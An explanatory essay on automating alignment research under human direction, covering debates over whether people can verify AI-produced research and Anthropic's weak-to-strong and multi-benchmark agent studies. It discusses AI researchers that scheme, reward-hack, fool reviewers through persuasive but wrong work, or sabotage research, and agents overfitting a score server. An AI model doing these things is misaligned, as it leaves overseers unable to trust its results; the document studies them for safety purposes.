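# Automating alignment research under human direction, and whether people can check what AI discovers

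## What does it mean to automate alignment research under human direction?

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend, and how to find out whether they do. People used to do all of this work, but AI companies now give a growing part of it to AI agents, which are programs that use language models to write code, run experiments and report the results. An agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments with little human help is called an automated alignment researcher, or AAR. The usual proposal is to keep such agents under human direction, which means that people choose the problems, the measures of success and how resources are used, while AI does the research. Whether this is safe depends a good deal on exactly which decisions people make and which they leave to AI.

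### One project, step by step

Language models tend to agree with their users, sometimes even when the user is plainly wrong. Researchers call this sycophancy. For example, if a user says they are fairly sure that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and then asks whether it is, the model may say yes.

Suppose a team wants to reduce sycophancy. Somebody first has to choose that problem, deciding that it deserves the next three months more than deception or privacy leaks do. The team then needs a measure. An obvious one is how often the model agrees with the user on a list of questions that each include a false claim. That count is an alignment proxy, something measurable that stands in for alignment itself. Next the team proposes a method, perhaps training on a few thousand sample conversations in which the assistant politely corrects the user. To run the experiment, it trains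 the model on those conversations, scores it again, and checks that the model has not become worse at mathematics or begun to contradict users who are right.

The two remaining steps are harder to write down as a procedure. Suppose the rate of agreement has dropped from 40% to 5%. The team must first interpret the drop. The model may have become more willing to correct people, or it may only have learned to recognise the format of the test questions. Then someone has to decide what the result implies for deployment, by weighing it with everything else the developers know in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the system is to be safe to deploy.

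AI agents have already carried out the middle of such a project. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AARs to work on ten failures that have public benchmarks, including sycophancy, one failure at a time. Each AAR, built on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, searched the literature, proposed a training method and data, trained the target model for about half an hour on a single processor, looked at the benchmark scores and tried again. The best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Chen and colleagues say they chose this kind of problem partly because it is comparatively safe to automate, since an objective benchmark rather than a fallible human determines whether a fix works. That is true of the scoring, but people still had to judge whether the benchmarks were good, and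 no benchmark can establish what a better score means for a model in use.

In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2026), a researcher at Forethought, divides the work into three kinds. Empirical research involves designing and running experiments, given some notion of the aim. Conceptual research involves working out what the aim is and how to measure it. Direct alignment work makes a particular AI system more aligned, for instance through its training data. He thinks the three differ in what it takes to automate them and in how much damage a subtly misaligned AI researcher could do, and he regards empirical research as the most obvious fit for current systems. By his division, the AARs that worked on sycophancy did direct alignment work with some empirical research, while people did the conceptual work of deciding what should count as sycophancy.

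### What people keep at an early and at a late stage

The share that stays with people need not stay fixed. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, give two sketches of an automated research programme, one early and one late. All four work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. Laid over the six steps of the sycophancy project, their sketches come out roughly like this:

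| Step | Early stage | Late stage |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | People set the research directions | AI proposes directions; people steer at a high level and allocate resources |
| Choosing the measure | People | AI invents new measures |
| Proposing methods | AI, working towards targets that people set | AI |
| Running experiments | AI | AI |
| Interpreting results | People make the judgements that matter most | AI, with people evaluating its output |
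| Deciding what the results imply for deployment | People assemble the safety assessment | AI increasingly assembles the assessment; people evaluate it |

Bowkis and colleagues compare human researchers at the late stage to a funding body that reviews what a grant has produced. This is a much weaker kind of direction. People can still refuse to fund a line of work or to believe its conclusions, but they no longer choose how the work is measured. On a strict reading of "human direction", one of its three parts is therefore missing. A company that promises to keep people in charge of AI research could mean either arrangement.

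Even in the early stage, the division of work between people and AI is less clear than it looks in the table. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of automated red teaming, in which an agent tries to provoke bad behaviour from a model. In practice, the agent decides which behaviours to look for, how to build the test situation, how to interpret an ambiguous transcript and how to present the findings. Each decision is small, but together they affect whether the experiment was valid, which people are supposed to judge.

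### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Some of these steps are much easier to check than others. Bowkis and colleagues, borrowing from the alignment researcher Jan Leike, place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A task is crisp if people can verify success and experts agree about it. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are both crisp tasks. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria for success, and reasonable experts may disagree about it, as they do about what a research paper implies.

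Fuzzy tasks can still be easy to judge. Hardly anyone could write down a rule for whether a photograph contains a bus, but nearly everyone can answer correctly by looking. Human judgement is systematically flawed, however, on what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. Hiring more reviewers and averaging their judgements can reduce random mistakes, but it can't remove a bias that all the reviewers share. The paper's historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists supposed light to travel through. They widely accepted it on poor evidence until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to give it up.

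For example, alignment researchers may deliberately give a weak model a flaw in order to study it, and then have to judge how much the results reveal about whether a far more capable model is scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Alignment has more questions like this than research on making AI more capable. Researchers can test whether a model is getting better at mathematics by giving it problems and counting the right answers, but they can't safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm, so they measure a proxy and use it to argue about what the model would do.

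Bowkis and colleagues name two hard-to-supervise tasks as especially important: drawing conclusions about alignment from proxies, and combining many pieces of evidence that share assumptions. In a footnote they add a third, steering a body of research and dividing resources among its directions. This third task is close to the definition of human direction, so if their analysis is right, the proposed division of labour leaves people with work they are not reliably good at. AI would not necessarily do it better, because agents that learn from human judgements can also learn the flaws in them.

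### Where the plan comes from

The plan to automate alignment research predates any AI agent that could carry it out. Bowkis and colleagues cite a 2022 piece by Leike as one of the models for the research programme they sketch. In 2023, Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, were leading a new OpenAI team called Superalignment that aimed to solve the alignment of superintelligence by mid-2027. OpenAI committed 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the effort.

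In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an interview with Filan, Leike said his team would train a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, establish that it could trust this system, and then ask it to work out how to align superintelligence. He expected the first such system to align a somewhat better version of itself, which would align the next, rather than work on superintelligence directly. Bowkis and colleagues describe the same process in general terms. Agent N and the human researchers gather evidence about Agent N+1, and if the assessment is good enough, Agent N+1 helps assess Agent N+2. This process needs a first agent that is not scheming, and the improvement from one agent to the next must be small enough that each agent can do the research its successor requires.

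Leike pictured AI taking over one kind of task that everyone on the team does, then another, while people concentrated on whatever was left. He wanted 99% or 99.9% of tasks automated, because nearly all the benefit comes from the last few percent. If all tasks take about equally long, automating 90% of them lets the same staff carry out ten times as much research. Automating 99% raises that to a hundred times, and 99.9% to a thousand. The team therefore has a continuing reason to reduce the human share.

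He also divided the tasks into two groups. One was ordinary machine-learning engineering, such as implementing experiments and looking at the results, which he expected the field to automate anyway. The other was the vaguer work of deciding which experiments would help people supervise AI or understand its inner workings, which the alignment team would be responsible for automating. He told Filan that humans should always stay in the loop somehow, even once they could no longer understand everything the systems were doing.

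OpenAI's current target is broader and later. *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the date for an automated AI researcher working under human supervision, and adds that such a system can also be a safety or alignment researcher.

### How far automation has gone

OpenAI announced in the same document, on 6 September 2026, that it had reached an intermediate goal, an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities, choose which ideas and results deserve more work, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The company's data fit that description fairly well. By mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, but very little of what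 the agents wrote was high-level planning. Over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

According to Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published later that month, its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Raj, *AI is now building AI*). The term comes from a scale of 0 to 5 proposed in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. At level 3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of a task under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. At level 5 it is autonomous. More than 90% of Anthropic's work was at level 3 or above,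 and none of the work it measured was at level 5.

Both companies measured themselves. OpenAI says it has its intern "according to our measurements", and it used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese-language news report, explains that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, had Claude study how its staff and models carried them out, and had separate Claude models assign the levels. Epoch AI calls ratings on its scale "quite subjective". The figures also cover AI research and development as a whole, most of which has nothing to do with alignment. Raj reports that in one sample week in July, safety work used around 6% of the computing power Anthropic spent on AI research and development. How much of Anthropic's alignment research Claude leads is unknown.

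Some outside evidence exists, but it is incomplete. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and had access to unreleased results and to staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's conclusions that Anthropic's models were improving at nearly twice their earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that the use of AI in research and development accounted for about 80% of the present improvement. Anthropic's researchers used the models mainly as assistants. METR acknowledged that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence it considered most useful from the public version, so readers must take more on trust than usual. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, concluded in October in *Recursive Self-Improvement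 and Automated AI Research and Development* that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda. That would place the leading companies within the early sketch.

They may not stay there long. In November, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #193* quoted a warning from the amended prospectus for Anthropic's share offering that the company may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI.

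### Undetected error and alien science

One worry about all this is undetected error. An AAR produces a result that looks right, people review it and pass it, and it is wrong. In the sycophancy project, the agent's training conversations might happen to resemble the test questions, so that the score improves while the model goes on flattering people in longer and less tidy exchanges. Bowkis and colleagues argue that errors like this could lead developers to a confident and badly mistaken safety assessment without any agent intending to deceive them. (An AI researcher that sabotaged the work on purpose would be a separate danger.)

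The other worry is that people may become unable to follow the work. The usual name for this comes from Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (14 April 2026), which describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model on a weaker model's flawed labels. This setup stands in for people supervising a system cleverer than themselves. Human researchers chose the problem and how to score it, and gave each copy a deliberately vague starting point, and the agents did the rest of the work. Anthropic says it picked a problem with a single objective measure of success, and that most alignment problems are much less neat.

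Anthropic's researchers could still interpret what the agents had done and why. They warned that the agents' ideas could later become much harder to verify, or corrupted in ways that people would struggle to catch, resulting in an "alien science". Such science might be correct, but nobody could be very confident that it was, and human reviewers would have difficulty finding any mistakes in it.

Anthropic also suggested in April that the main bottleneck in alignment research could move from having ideas to evaluating them. Something similar has already happened in its engineering. The technology outlet The Decoder reported that human code review had become the new bottleneck by June. That month, Anthropic set out its scenarios for the future and saw itself on a path where AI multiplies what a small staff can do and people keep control of the direction.

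## Why might setting goals and auditing results be enough?

Supporters of automated alignment research mostly accept that people will end up doing very little of it by hand. They think a small human share can be enough if people keep the right parts. Their case comes down to four premises:

1. People can state goals for alignment research that are worth pursuing.
2. Judging a piece of research is easier than producing it, so people can check far more work than they could do themselves.
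3. The AI researcher that people need first is only about as good as they are, and it works in a field they know.
4. Each generation of AI only has to help align a successor slightly stronger than itself.

If all four premises are true, people can choose the problems and audit the answers while AI does the work in between. They don't have to work out themselves how to align a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. The premise about judging research matters most because the others depend on it. For example, knowing a field helps an overseer only if that knowledge is enough to tell good work from bad.

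### A researcher as good as people

Jan Leike, who had by then moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, restated the plan in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). Leike argued that people have to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research, and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. They don't have to align a superintelligence themselves, which might be extremely difficult. If people could have worked out how to do that, a model of equal ability can too. Its overseers will be able to read and understand what it is doing, because alignment research is their own field.

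The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained the reasoning in a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* The goal is to build what he calls an "alignment MVP", a term he takes from Leike and that alludes to the "minimum viable product" a start-up builds first. This is an AI that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. If people could build an aligned superintelligence without help from AI, they could also build an alignment MVP, because a superintelligence would count as one and a weaker system should be no harder to make safe. They could then use the MVP to help build the aligned superintelligence. So this approach is feasible whenever people could succeed on their own, and it may be feasible even when they couldn't.

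Both routes could also fail, as Carlsmith acknowledges. The argument also leaves out that a trustworthy human-level researcher is useful only to people who can tell that they have one. The second half of Leike's requirement, trust, therefore needs its own support.

Leike's evidence that people can set the goals is that several areas of alignment research already have a measure of progress. Research on training a strong model with a weaker model's labels, the problem that Anthropic later gave its nine agents, has a score called performance gap recovered. If the weak teacher gets 60% of questions right, the strong model would get 90% with perfect labels, and it gets 81% with the weak teacher's labels, training has closed 21 of the 30 points, or 70% of the gap. Finished models can be tested by automated auditing, in which one AI places the target model in a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown,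 and tries to get it to misbehave, and a separate AI judges the transcript. Leike calls this very imperfect but the best alignment metric so far. Where no measure exists, he suggests writing a rubric, letting the agents optimise for it, and rewriting it until it is hard to cheat.

He had made the general point in an earlier post, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), arguing that a problem becomes much easier to make progress on once researchers have a system that just about works and a proxy for whether a change is an improvement. Researchers can't optimize a proxy indefinitely, but some are useful for a while before a better one is needed.

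This is decent support for the areas on his list, but it is weaker for the rest of the field, as Leike acknowledges. He reports that his team spent a good part of 2025 trying to extend human supervision to hard fuzzy tasks and didn't make much progress. They don't really know why, but their best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which they had reliable answers don't benefit from reasoning, so their techniques had nothing to add. He also says that automated alignment research is itself a hard fuzzy task. He argues that the measurable areas are still enough to start with, and that automating the engineering alone would free up most of a researcher's time, even if research taste, the judgement about which questions are worth pursuing, stayed with people.

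The claim that overseers know the field will hold only for a limited time. In January, Leike described current alignment work as "easy mode", because people could still read and understand what the models wrote. Once they can't, he expects the work to feel like "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust". In some areas, overseers could lose the advantage that Leike's argument gives them sooner than in others. An AI researcher that is roughly human-level overall could already be well ahead of them in mathematics and behind them in choosing experiments.

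### Is judging research easier than doing it?

For some problems, auditing the results is plainly enough. It takes some work to find the two prime numbers whose product is 8,051, but anyone with a pencil can check that 83 times 97 is right. With bigger numbers the difference becomes enormous. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes. A computer can check a proposed factorisation of the product in a split second, but finding it is practically impossible. This is close to the best case for auditing, because the checker doesn't need to know how anybody found the answer or whether they were honest.

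Leike thinks that judging work is easier than doing it across a very wide range of tasks. His 2022 post points out that spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build. His evidence closest to research comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that had two committees review the same papers. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours or more, while four three-hour reviews take 12. Yet the committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, and agreed on accepting the most highly rated papers 94% of the time.

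The 77% agreement rate is weaker evidence than it may seem. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them, mostly because both would reject the same papers. Two committees can also agree and both be wrong. Leike claims only that the experiment supports his principle for the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

He also lists exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is really yours. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't test what is in the bottle without expensive laboratory equipment, and the market is full of products that don't contain what they claim. The supplements seem to me the more worrying precedent—

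where buyers can't check quality, sellers have little reason to supply it.

The premise fails most clearly for hidden flaws. Suppose an agent hands over a large program for training a model, and an auditor has to decide whether it is sound. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, explains that if somebody names a line and an input that makes it go wrong, the auditor can confirm the bug far more easily than they could have found it. But the auditor has to decide whether the program has any flaw at all, on any line and for any input. One confirmed bug shows that the program is faulty, while a week without finding one is much weaker evidence that it is sound. Leike concedes in his 2022 post that if reviewers can't run a piece of code, rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it.

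Computer science has an extreme example of work that is easier to produce than to check. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will stop. An auditor can still reject any program whose behaviour isn't obvious and ask for a plainer one. Leike similarly proposes that people discard any alignment research they can't rigorously evaluate. This policy works as long as enough of the useful research comes in a form that people can evaluate.

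John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in the discussion of Leike's 2022 post *A minimal viable product for alignment* that a process which searches for strategies that look promising to a human reviewer will also favour strategies that fool the reviewer. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people optimise for it. It can happen without any intent to deceive, because the search selects proposals for being convincing, whether or not they are correct.

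Another participant illustrated the problem with made-up numbers. In this example, 2^200 possible proposals would look promising to a reviewer, and 2^100 of those are correct. A search that selects only for looking promising would have a 1 in 2^100 chance, or about 1 in 10^30, of finding a correct one. More careful review helps by reducing the number of proposals that look promising. The participant guessed that 2^250 proposals might survive a day of thought by a top researcher and 2^150 might survive five years, which would still leave 2^50 persuasive proposals for every correct one.

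One reply in the same thread was that the counting argument applies to human researchers too. Most of the persuasive papers a person could write are also wrong, yet human research still makes progress. Wentworth answered that people don't rely on the paper alone. They know how they arrived at their own ideas and can explain their reasoning to others, and reasoning is harder to fake than a conclusion. He expects an AI's thinking to be so unlike a person's that it would be easier for the AI to produce a human-looking line of reasoning than to actually follow one. The counting argument therefore shows that overseers can't rely on appearances alone, and how much it matters depends on what other evidence they have.

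Wentworth and his critics also disagree about why some fields are easy to judge. He thinks mathematics, physics and computer science are easy because they have robust definitions of the things they study, and that alignment has nothing comparable yet. One critic replied that good definitions are easier to recognise than to invent, and placed alignment somewhere in the middle. A third participant pointed to AES, a widely used encryption standard. Designing it took perhaps a tenth of the effort that cryptographers had spent learning what a good cipher looks like, and they still can't prove that it is secure. If alignment is similar, judging alignment research will become easy only after people have done a lot of work on how to judge it.

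One of Leike's two defences is that if alignment research were no easier to judge than to produce, human research would be in trouble too, because someone who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else. That is true, but the more likely problem is that a wrong solution might convince people as easily as a right one, since people often accept informal arguments with hidden flaws.

His other defence, made in the discussion with Wentworth, relies on a weak claim instead of a strong one. The strong claim, which he thought unlikely to be true, is that people can tell good alignment proposals from bad ones, or at least never accept a bad one. (Rejecting good proposals matters much less, since the AI can generate more.) The weak claim is that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them. He was fairly optimistic that this would be enough to supervise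 even superhuman research. But relying on the weak claim changes the plan, because the auditors then depend on AI to do the auditing.

### Three kinds of research

Carlsmith's essay makes the dispute easier to settle piece by piece, because he asks what people have to go on when they judge a given kind of work. He distinguishes three kinds:

- In "number go up" work there is a crisp quantity to improve, such as how accurately a model predicts text or how rarely it flatters users.
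- In normal empirical science people also have to ask whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. These questions are fuzzier, but further experiments and mathematics help to answer them.
- In conceptual research neither experiments nor formal methods help much, and people can only think and argue. Philosophy and forecasting the far future are his standard examples.

Carlsmith counts research as normal science if people can test its results, however much hard thinking it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was an enormous conceptual advance, but it qualifies because it made predictions that physicists could test. Much alignment research is normal science too, and Carlsmith is reasonably hopeful about automating it because people have a good record of evaluating physics and biology. Their record in philosophy and politics is much worse, and some disputes in alignment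 have also been hard to settle. Carlsmith cites a complaint by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, that people had spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or another researcher, Paul Christiano, without working out who was right, even though both were human and, by his account, honest.

Some alignment work has to be conceptual in this sense, including identifying threats that nobody can yet test for and choosing an overall strategy. Carlsmith expects this work to be the hardest to evaluate. He still thinks people may reach an alignment MVP mostly through empirical work, and that automated empirical work could then help with the conceptual kind.

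To explain how, he separates two ways of judging something. Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can study the book or find out who wrote it and how. Automated empirical researchers could improve both approaches. They could run many experiments on methods that help people judge work directly. They could also study models' internal workings, and how models that behave well on tasks people can check behave on tasks they can't. This would help people learn when to trust the process behind the work. People would then apply the better tools to conceptual research.

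Carlsmith admits that experiments on evaluation need tasks with known answers, and that philosophy has few of those. Researchers would have to test their methods in other fields and hope that the results carry over. He also grants that showing an alignment MVP to be safe is partly conceptual work, because it requires combining many kinds of evidence. Bowkis and colleagues count this among the tasks that are hard to supervise. So even if most of the research is empirical, people would still face a hard conceptual judgement when they decide whether to rely on the result.

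A commenter on the essay questioned whether empirical science is as easy to check as Carlsmith suggests. The commenter had looked up how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters and found two figures, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating the experiments would have confirmed both. Probably one experiment rested on a false assumption and measured something else. Carlsmith replied that if an AI proposed this explanation, people could test it. The commenter answered that people can check a missing idea once the AI has named it, but can't check a report that nothing is missing. The auditor of the training program had the same problem with bugs.

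Another reader suggested that capabilities research, the work of making AI more powerful, might be inherently easier to automate than alignment research, however much effort goes into automating alignment. Companies can ultimately measure capabilities by objective results such as revenue, or later the output of chips and electricity, but for alignment they have only human judgement, which may be faulty. Developers can also usually recover from a failed attempt to make AI more capable, but may not recover from a failed attempt to align it.

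Carlsmith basically agreed. He called this very possible and said it was one reason to slow capabilities down, with norms and laws likely to play an important part. But he also pointed out that capabilities researchers have trouble too when their agents tell them what they want to hear or engage in reward hacking, which means raising a score in a way that defeats its purpose. Companies therefore have a strong commercial reason to fix those problems. This helps only with problems the two fields share, and Carlsmith worries that the fixes could arrive too late. Even if human direction works well, alignment research could still be too slow to keep up with capabilities.

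### One generation at a time

The bootstrapping premise is attractive because it replaces one step that looks impossible with many small ones. Leike wrote in January that he expected the automated alignment researcher to come from incremental improvements to existing models, so safeguards could improve along with them. His evidence was that Anthropic's models had behaved steadily better over about six months of 2025, as measured by automated audits, and that simple changes to training had been very effective.

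Two arguments from online discussions support him. A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argued that developers already have models that are pretty smart and very aligned, and can use them to monitor the next generation. A contributor to the discussion around *Sharp left turn discourse* argued that smooth progress lets developers gain experience with each generation and fix what they missed. The same contributor warned that this argument could fail if AI systems improve themselves, especially with no human in the loop. Automating AI research could make each generation a bigger jump from the last and leave less time to inspect it.

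Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote the essay that prompted the first of these comments. Hubinger (2025) thinks using AI to work on the hard parts of alignment is a very good plan. But he points out that overseeing systems less capable than people should never have been very difficult. When he wrote, in November 2025, people could still find a model's faults by reading what it had done. Success under those conditions is only weak evidence about systems whose work is too complex for people to follow. A long run of successful small steps can therefore be misleading if people could follow the work at every step.

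He gives four reasons why people can't leave the hard parts to AI. Automation is gradual, so alignment research may still need a lot of human work when the hard problems arrive. The automated researcher must itself be aligned, which may require solving some of those problems first. People who have never worked on the hard problems won't know what they are building the researcher for, or how to tell whether it is doing well. And if companies are racing, the AI may not have enough time to finish. The third reason matters directly for auditing, because overseers understand alignment research today by doing it, and it isn't clear how long that understanding would last if they stopped.

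### When could people hand the work over?

At some point on this path, human direction stops making much difference. In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, Josh Clymer (2025) asks what conditions would make that safe. He imagines agents that complete 10,000 four-hour research tasks every day, which is about 20 years of work for one person. A human researcher might still approve each deployment but could not keep up with the work behind it. Clymer counts the work as handed over once AI does most of a company's AI research and human oversight has little bearing on safety, regardless of the company's rules.

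He asks only whether AI would do better than the people it replaces on a particular task, such as building a safe successor, because people also make mistakes, leak secrets and stop paying attention to alarms. He therefore requires the AI to be more trustworthy than those people and more capable at everything that matters for the task.

He suggests assessing the AI's capability much like a job candidate's. Developers can question the AI at length and watch how it performs in everyday work. To see how it handles long projects, they can remove the AI research of 2024 and 2025 from its training data and ask it to rediscover the results.

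Clymer considers an AI trustworthy if its behaviour in tests is a good guide to its behaviour on the real task. Developers would have to establish beforehand that the AI acts more safely than people in tests, that the tests resemble the real task, and that the AI isn't behaving well merely to pass them. If all three hold, he argues, it would be odd for the AI's behaviour to change suddenly once it took over the real task. He thinks that establishing that the AI isn't behaving well merely to pass the tests is a tractable research problem, and easier than coping with a huge jump from the tests to the real task.

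That jump is a problem because the real task may amount to years of human work, and a test that resembled it would be extremely expensive. Clymer's alternative is another kind of bootstrapping. The agents start out behaving safely on tasks that people have tested, then test one another on slightly harder tasks and correct any faults they find. He compares this to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the centre after a small nudge, but says he doesn't know whether alignment works like that. The agents' faults would also have to be fairly independent, because copies of one model could all miss the same problem.

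People could still audit the research that led up to the handover, though Clymer doesn't expect them to read all of it. A reviewer might ask whether the agents had considered a particular objection, read the relevant part of the records, and then move on to the next objection. For this to work, the agents would have to set out their research so that a reviewer could check each claim separately against its stated assumptions, and reviewers would have to think of the right objections.

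Clymer expects capability to be fairly easy to verify, because it requires only behavioural tests. That seems right for engineering, but the skills he wants from a replacement include conceptual ability, anticipating threats and noticing where it might be wrong. Asking an AI to rediscover the research of 2024 tests it on questions people have already answered, while the replacement will face new ones. One of his strategies is to ask the AI whether people should hand the work over to it. He notes that even if the AI were honest and had excellent judgement, the developers wouldn't know which considerations it ought to think through. He therefore wants human researchers to work out in some detail what the task involves before they hand it over.

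## What have automated alignment researchers achieved so far?

The case for human direction depends on people being able to set a measurable goal and leave the research to AI. Anthropic tried this in two studies, in April and August 2026. In both, the agents scored far higher than human researchers on the same problems. But neither comparison was on equal terms, and some of the agents' methods didn't work in other settings.

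### A stand-in for supervising superhuman AI

The April study was about weak-to-strong supervision, in which researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's labels, as a stand-in for humans supervising superhuman AI. For example, a weak model might label thousands of pairs of chatbot replies by which one people would prefer, and get many of them wrong. A stronger model trained on those labels could learn to copy the mistakes. But its earlier training may already have taught it to tell good replies from bad ones, in which case even flawed labels may be enough to bring that ability out.

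Performance gap recovered, or PGR, measures how far this succeeds:

PGR = (trained score − weak score) / (ceiling − weak score)

The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. Suppose the weak model gets 60% of the pairs right and the ceiling is 80%. A method that brings the strong model to 64.6% has a PGR of 4.6/20, or 0.23, and one that brings it to 79.4% has a PGR of 19.4/20, or 0.97. The PGR is negative if the strong model ends up worse than the weak model.

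Researchers can work out the ceiling only because they have the correct labels, which they deliberately hide. Nobody would have such labels for a task on which an AI system outperformed every human judge. Researchers hope that methods that work when the labels are available will still work when they aren't.

### Nine agents and two researchers

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used two small open models of about half a billion and four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Training the larger one took less than two hours, so it was practical to try many ideas. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97. This cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per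 hour of agent work.

Each agent had its own isolated computing environment, but the nine shared their findings and code. The researchers removed the correct labels from these environments. To find out how well an idea worked, an agent sent its predictions to a remote server, which returned a PGR. The agents didn't have to follow a fixed procedure, because they had done worse with one in earlier trials. Without one, they would often test a doubtful assumption with a small experiment before committing to a full training run.

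Some of the difference between 0.23 and 0.97 comes from the different conditions the researchers and agents worked under. The researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and ask the server for a score as often as they liked. If an agent trains the same model 100 times with different random starting values and keeps the best-scoring version, part of that version's advantage will be luck on those particular questions. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring in effect turned their test set into a validation set, the data researchers use to choose between versions of a model. So 0.97 is probably somewhat higher than the method would score on fresh questions of the same kind.

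### Other tasks and a larger model

A better test is whether the methods work on data that the agents weren't trying to improve performance on. Wen and colleagues applied two methods that the agents had developed on the chat task to two other tasks, judging whether maths solutions are correct and judging whether code is correct. They allowed themselves to adjust the methods' settings but not the methods themselves.

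Anthropic reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. The coding figure is about double what the researchers' own methods had achieved. The second method reached 0.75 on maths but made results worse on coding. It relied heavily on the strong model's own guesses before training, which were much poorer for code than for maths. The maths results are good evidence that the agents' methods didn't just happen to fit the chat questions. The coding results suggest that anyone reusing a method needs to know what it depends on.

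The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's normal training system. This method estimates how far to trust each of the weak model's labels. Before any training, it prompts the strong model to choose between two replies, using several wordings and showing the replies in both orders. It corrects the labels using those choices and an estimate of when the weak model tends to be wrong. It then trains the strong model on the corrected labels and uses the improved model to correct them again.

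On Sonnet 4 this produced a gain of half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. The model's initial preferences between the replies were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect this was partly because they had the model choose A or B without reasoning first.

Accounts of this trial differ on which method it used. Anthropic's announcement and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* both say it was the agents' most effective method. But Wen and colleagues say it was one that had scored 0.78 on the chat task, well below the record of 0.97. The trial therefore shows that one good method failed to carry over on a first attempt, but not how the best one would have done. Wen and colleagues still draw a fairly general lesson from it, that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data where the agents found them.

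### Ten failures with benchmarks

In the August study, Chen and colleagues gave a team of five agents up to 48 hours to work on each of the ten failures, including sycophancy. They scored each team on three to five benchmarks to make it harder to succeed by overfitting a single test.

For each benchmark, they calculated the share of the gap to a perfect score that training had closed. If a model scores 60% before training and 80% afterwards, training has closed half of the 40-point gap. They then averaged the shares using a geometric mean, which multiplies the n shares together and takes the nth root.

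An agent scored by the geometric mean can't do well by neglecting the hardest benchmark. Suppose a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks but only 1% on a third. The ordinary average is 54%, but the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.01, or about 19%. A method that closed 50% of the gap on all three would score 50%. If the third benchmark didn't improve at all, the score would be zero, whatever the results on the other two.

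Chen and colleagues also tested what happens without this protection. They scored one team on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys an instruction hidden in the text it is processing. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but 2.0% and −11.9% on two others, the negative figure meaning that the model got worse. They repeated the test with three teams working on jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request so that a model will comply with it. Each team improved the score on the benchmark that counted, but the average change on the others was close to zero.

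With several benchmarks, the agents did much better. For each failure, Chen and colleagues also held back one benchmark that the agents never saw, and the top method improved on the untrained model in all ten cases. Chen and colleagues report these results for the benchmarks that the agents were working on:

| Failure | Gap closed | What was new in the hidden benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Text adventures that set reward against ethics |
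| Deception | 82% | Different incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection | 79% | An agent using tools |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | An unfamiliar type of attack |
| Social bias | 60% | Scenes with two people and new occupations |
| Privacy violation | 57% | A different privacy law |
| Power seeking | 41% | Games the agents had not worked on |
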